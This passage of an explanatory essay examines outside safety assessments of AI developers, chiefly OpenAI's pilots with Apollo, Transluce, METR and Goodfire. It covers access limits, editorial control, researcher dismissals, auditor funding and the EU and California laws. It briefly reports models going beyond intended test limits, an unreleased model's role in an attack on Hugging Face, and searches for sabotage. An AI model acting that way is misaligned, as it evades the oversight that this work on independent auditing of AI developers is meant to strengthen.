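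UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers' access covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, or for reasons of security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold information simply because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but outsiders will find it hard to check because almost anything embarrassing about a model's training is also likely to be confidential.

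The rules for discussions with employees are stricter. The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo as saying it can publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules seem a fair safeguard against repeating rumours.

The rule for employees who aren't on the approved list is harder to defend. If one of them contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee worried about a cover-up would therefore have to let the company know they were talking to Apollo. This cuts Apollo off from what the fraud surveys suggest is probably the best source on anything managers are hiding.

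Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the clearest account any of the assessors has given. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts, selected internal tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each team member.

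Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant access and shows readers where the evidence is limited. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will receive the unredacted report.

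The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. One of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another unreleased model, the board's committee would hear about it, but the public would not.

OpenAI chose the training run for METR to assess in the first phase. Within that run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and decide how to search for misbehaviour. A developer's largest run is a likely place for new kinds of misbehaviour to appear, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen this one to steer METR towards something harmless. But the first phase covers only one run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope.

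**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI to monitor training and correct undesired behaviour, and will publish some of what they learn. This work may make the models safer, but it resembles consultancy more than an audit, so counting Goodfire as a fourth independent check would overstate its role.

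The pilots fall short of the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An ordinary OpenAI employee can read the company's internal Slack messages and talk to other employees without asking. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, which led the reconstruction of the German wiki incident, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read those messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

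OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which gives some support to the idea that the pilots are a first step. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. Those are the things a reader of its safety framework most needs someone to verify, and longer visits wouldn't fill the gap.

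Parts of the Apollo and Transluce pilots go beyond AAL-1 because the assessors see internal models and records, but none of the four pilots has the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires. The access may be too limited to answer even the pilots' narrower questions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The pilot is unfinished, and Apollo's reports will show whether the researchers were right.

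### Who controls what assessors publish

The September pledges covered publication as well as access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors, according to Reuters.

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

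Both companies disputed part of this. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. That is consistent with the Hugging Face investigation, but not with the review of OpenAI's monitoring system, where METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

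Anthropic said that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models work.

The exception for new evaluators may matter more than the rule, because it could apply to Anthropic's first embedded assessment. The evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. At the time of Reuters' report, Anthropic had not settled what Faculty would see or how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, Anthropic will have a right of approval that Amodei's pledge seemed to rule out. A company still getting to know an evaluator may reasonably want to read drafts and correct mistakes, but it can do both without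 a veto.

METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic was more open, because METR could publish unflattering findings and disclose that the company had redacted material. These terms seem closer to the September pledge than any OpenAI has yet agreed to, but they don't show what a less established evaluator would get.

Approval rights distort the overall picture even if every published report is accurate. Suppose developers commission ten assessments, four of which are unfavourable, and block two of those four. Readers see eight reports, a quarter of them unfavourable, when the true share is 40%. A public register that listed each assessment when it started would prevent this, because readers would notice that two reports never appeared.

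Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter in September, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. OpenAI published its principles the same month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the principles include time for a developer to fix problems before assessors publish them.

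The two lists are compatible on this point. If an assessor finds a way past a developer's security, attackers shouldn't learn about it before the developer has fixed it. But the delay needs a fixed limit. A limit of 90 days, for example, would give the developer time to fix the problem and let readers know roughly how old the findings are. Without a limit, the public would never hear about problems that the developer doesn't fix.

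### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation.

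The researchers and the company give conflicting accounts. Korbak wrote that managers told him in person that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. All three researchers think the official reason was a pretext.

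OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces a statement to the Wall Street Journal in which OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside assessors.

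Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers have an interest in clearing their names, and OpenAI has an interest in not appearing to punish critics. Companies have secrets that employees shouldn't pass on, and an employer may have good legal reasons not to publish details about people it has dismissed. But OpenAI could give the three a written list of what each shared, with whom and which rule it broke, and let someone outside management review it. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts both imply that OpenAI had not given all three such a list by 8 October.

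Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't, and in November it signed a new agreement with METR.

Other employees may have become more cautious whichever account is true, because they don't know exactly what the three did. Suppose three people at a developer know about a serious problem, and each has an independent 50% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The assessor then has about an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, the assessor's chance falls to 27%, even though the assessor's contract, desk and access to models haven't changed.

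The law only partly protects staff who answer an outside assessor's questions. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but the list doesn't include outside assessors. A developer could add protection by promising, in its agreement with an assessor, not to retaliate against employees who answer questions within the agreed scope.

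### Weighing the developers' reasons for limits

Developers have three main reasons for restricting assessors, and each justifies some restrictions better than others.

Reuters' sources emphasised the risk to trade secrets, because an assessor who has seen how one company trains its models could take valuable knowledge to a competitor. The companies were discussing whether to have employees observe assessors at work, and whether to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A temporary ban on individuals moving between companies would be reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods. But if such a ban applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and readers could no longer compare assessments of both developers by the same assessor.

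The need for secrecy justifies redacting particular details, such as the size of a training run, but not controlling the assessors' conclusions. One test is to compare what a developer redacts with what it publishes voluntarily. If it publishes its models' raw reasoning when they behave well, but calls the same kind of material confidential when they misbehave, secrecy is probably not the real reason for the redactions. Someone neither side controls could settle disputed redactions. Transluce's right to appeal to a board committee is only a partial solution, because the committee belongs to OpenAI's parent organisation.

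Security is a stronger argument, because outside testing has caused incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had found cases where its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Each person given access to an unreleased model is also another target for thieves. However, most of this risk comes from where and how assessors work, so a developer can reduce it without restricting what they see. OpenAI did so in the summer by using its own devices and keeping them on site. Security is also a poor reason to vet which employees an assessor may interview.

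Methods for outside assessments are also immature. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is of limited use when a model can act for hours without supervision. METR and Redwood's difficulty in analysing 1,300 transcripts is an example of what assessors still can't do well. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, concludes that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but can't replace it.

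That conclusion is probably right, and few critics would disagree with it, but it supports longer visits and more modest conclusions rather than less access. Someone who isn't sure which records matter needs to see more of them. The six days at OpenAI support the critics on this point, because the researchers didn't know in advance which transcripts were missing and found out by looking.

The critics mainly argue that assessors aren't independent if the developer decides what they investigate. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and can approve team members and choose whom they interview. Different terms are understandable when four organisations are studying different things, but they also make it easier for a developer to prefer whichever assessor asks for least, much as factories in Gujarat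 could choose lenient auditors.

The critics can overstate their case, because restricted investigations can still produce findings that hurt the developer, as METR and Redwood's did twice at OpenAI. If assessors refused every offer short of full access, the public would know less than it does now. The main danger is that people who read a headline such as "independent experts found no evidence of sabotage" won't realise how little the experts could see. Assessors can guard against this by stating, next to each conclusion, which evidence OpenAI refused them and what they would have needed to be confident.

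### Who funds the evaluators

METR and Transluce are nonprofits, and neither takes payment from OpenAI for these assessments. OpenAI covers the cost of computing power and gives Transluce's staff devices and a workspace. Both therefore need other funders to pay salaries, and those funders might have views about AI. Readers should check who the funders are and whether they hold shares in an AI developer.

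Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so it matters whether any developer it assesses is also a customer. Accenture is a large consulting firm, and its profit from other work with Anthropic could easily exceed Faculty's fee for an assessment. This problem was familiar in accounting before Enron collapsed, when Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from companies it audited.

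According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a company that could still receive another offer from the developer it assesses has a financial reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with developers. They also propose standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Paying assessors from a common fund would help only if they also had a guaranteed right of access, since METR takes no fee and still worried about being invited back.

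### What the law adds

So far, developers have let assessors in voluntarily. OpenAI says its pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September. Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the one-page accord. According to Reuters, the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. It is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". A developer could probably satisfy it with any of OpenAI's four pilots, or with something much weaker.

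The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders more power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself if a developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a very large-scale risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

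Experts appointed by the Commission wouldn't depend on the developer to invite them back, which would change the bargaining considerably. But the EU AI Act only lets the Commission evaluate models. It doesn't require the Commission to do so on a schedule or to publish what it finds. The EU code of practice also commits developers to using independent evaluators for their riskiest models, though the developer still chooses the evaluator. The code makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

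American states have mostly asked AI developers to disclose information about outside assessments rather than to have them done. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use any.

An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Developers would have had a good reason to seek certification, but also to look for the easiest certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have required auditors to register with the state before carrying out audits required by other state laws, and let people report misconduct by registered auditors. Registration makes it possible to exclude a bad auditor, but, as in Gujarat, only if someone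 re-checks the auditor's work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If such a body also set standard terms for access, staff interviews and redactions, assessors would no longer have to negotiate them with the company they assess.
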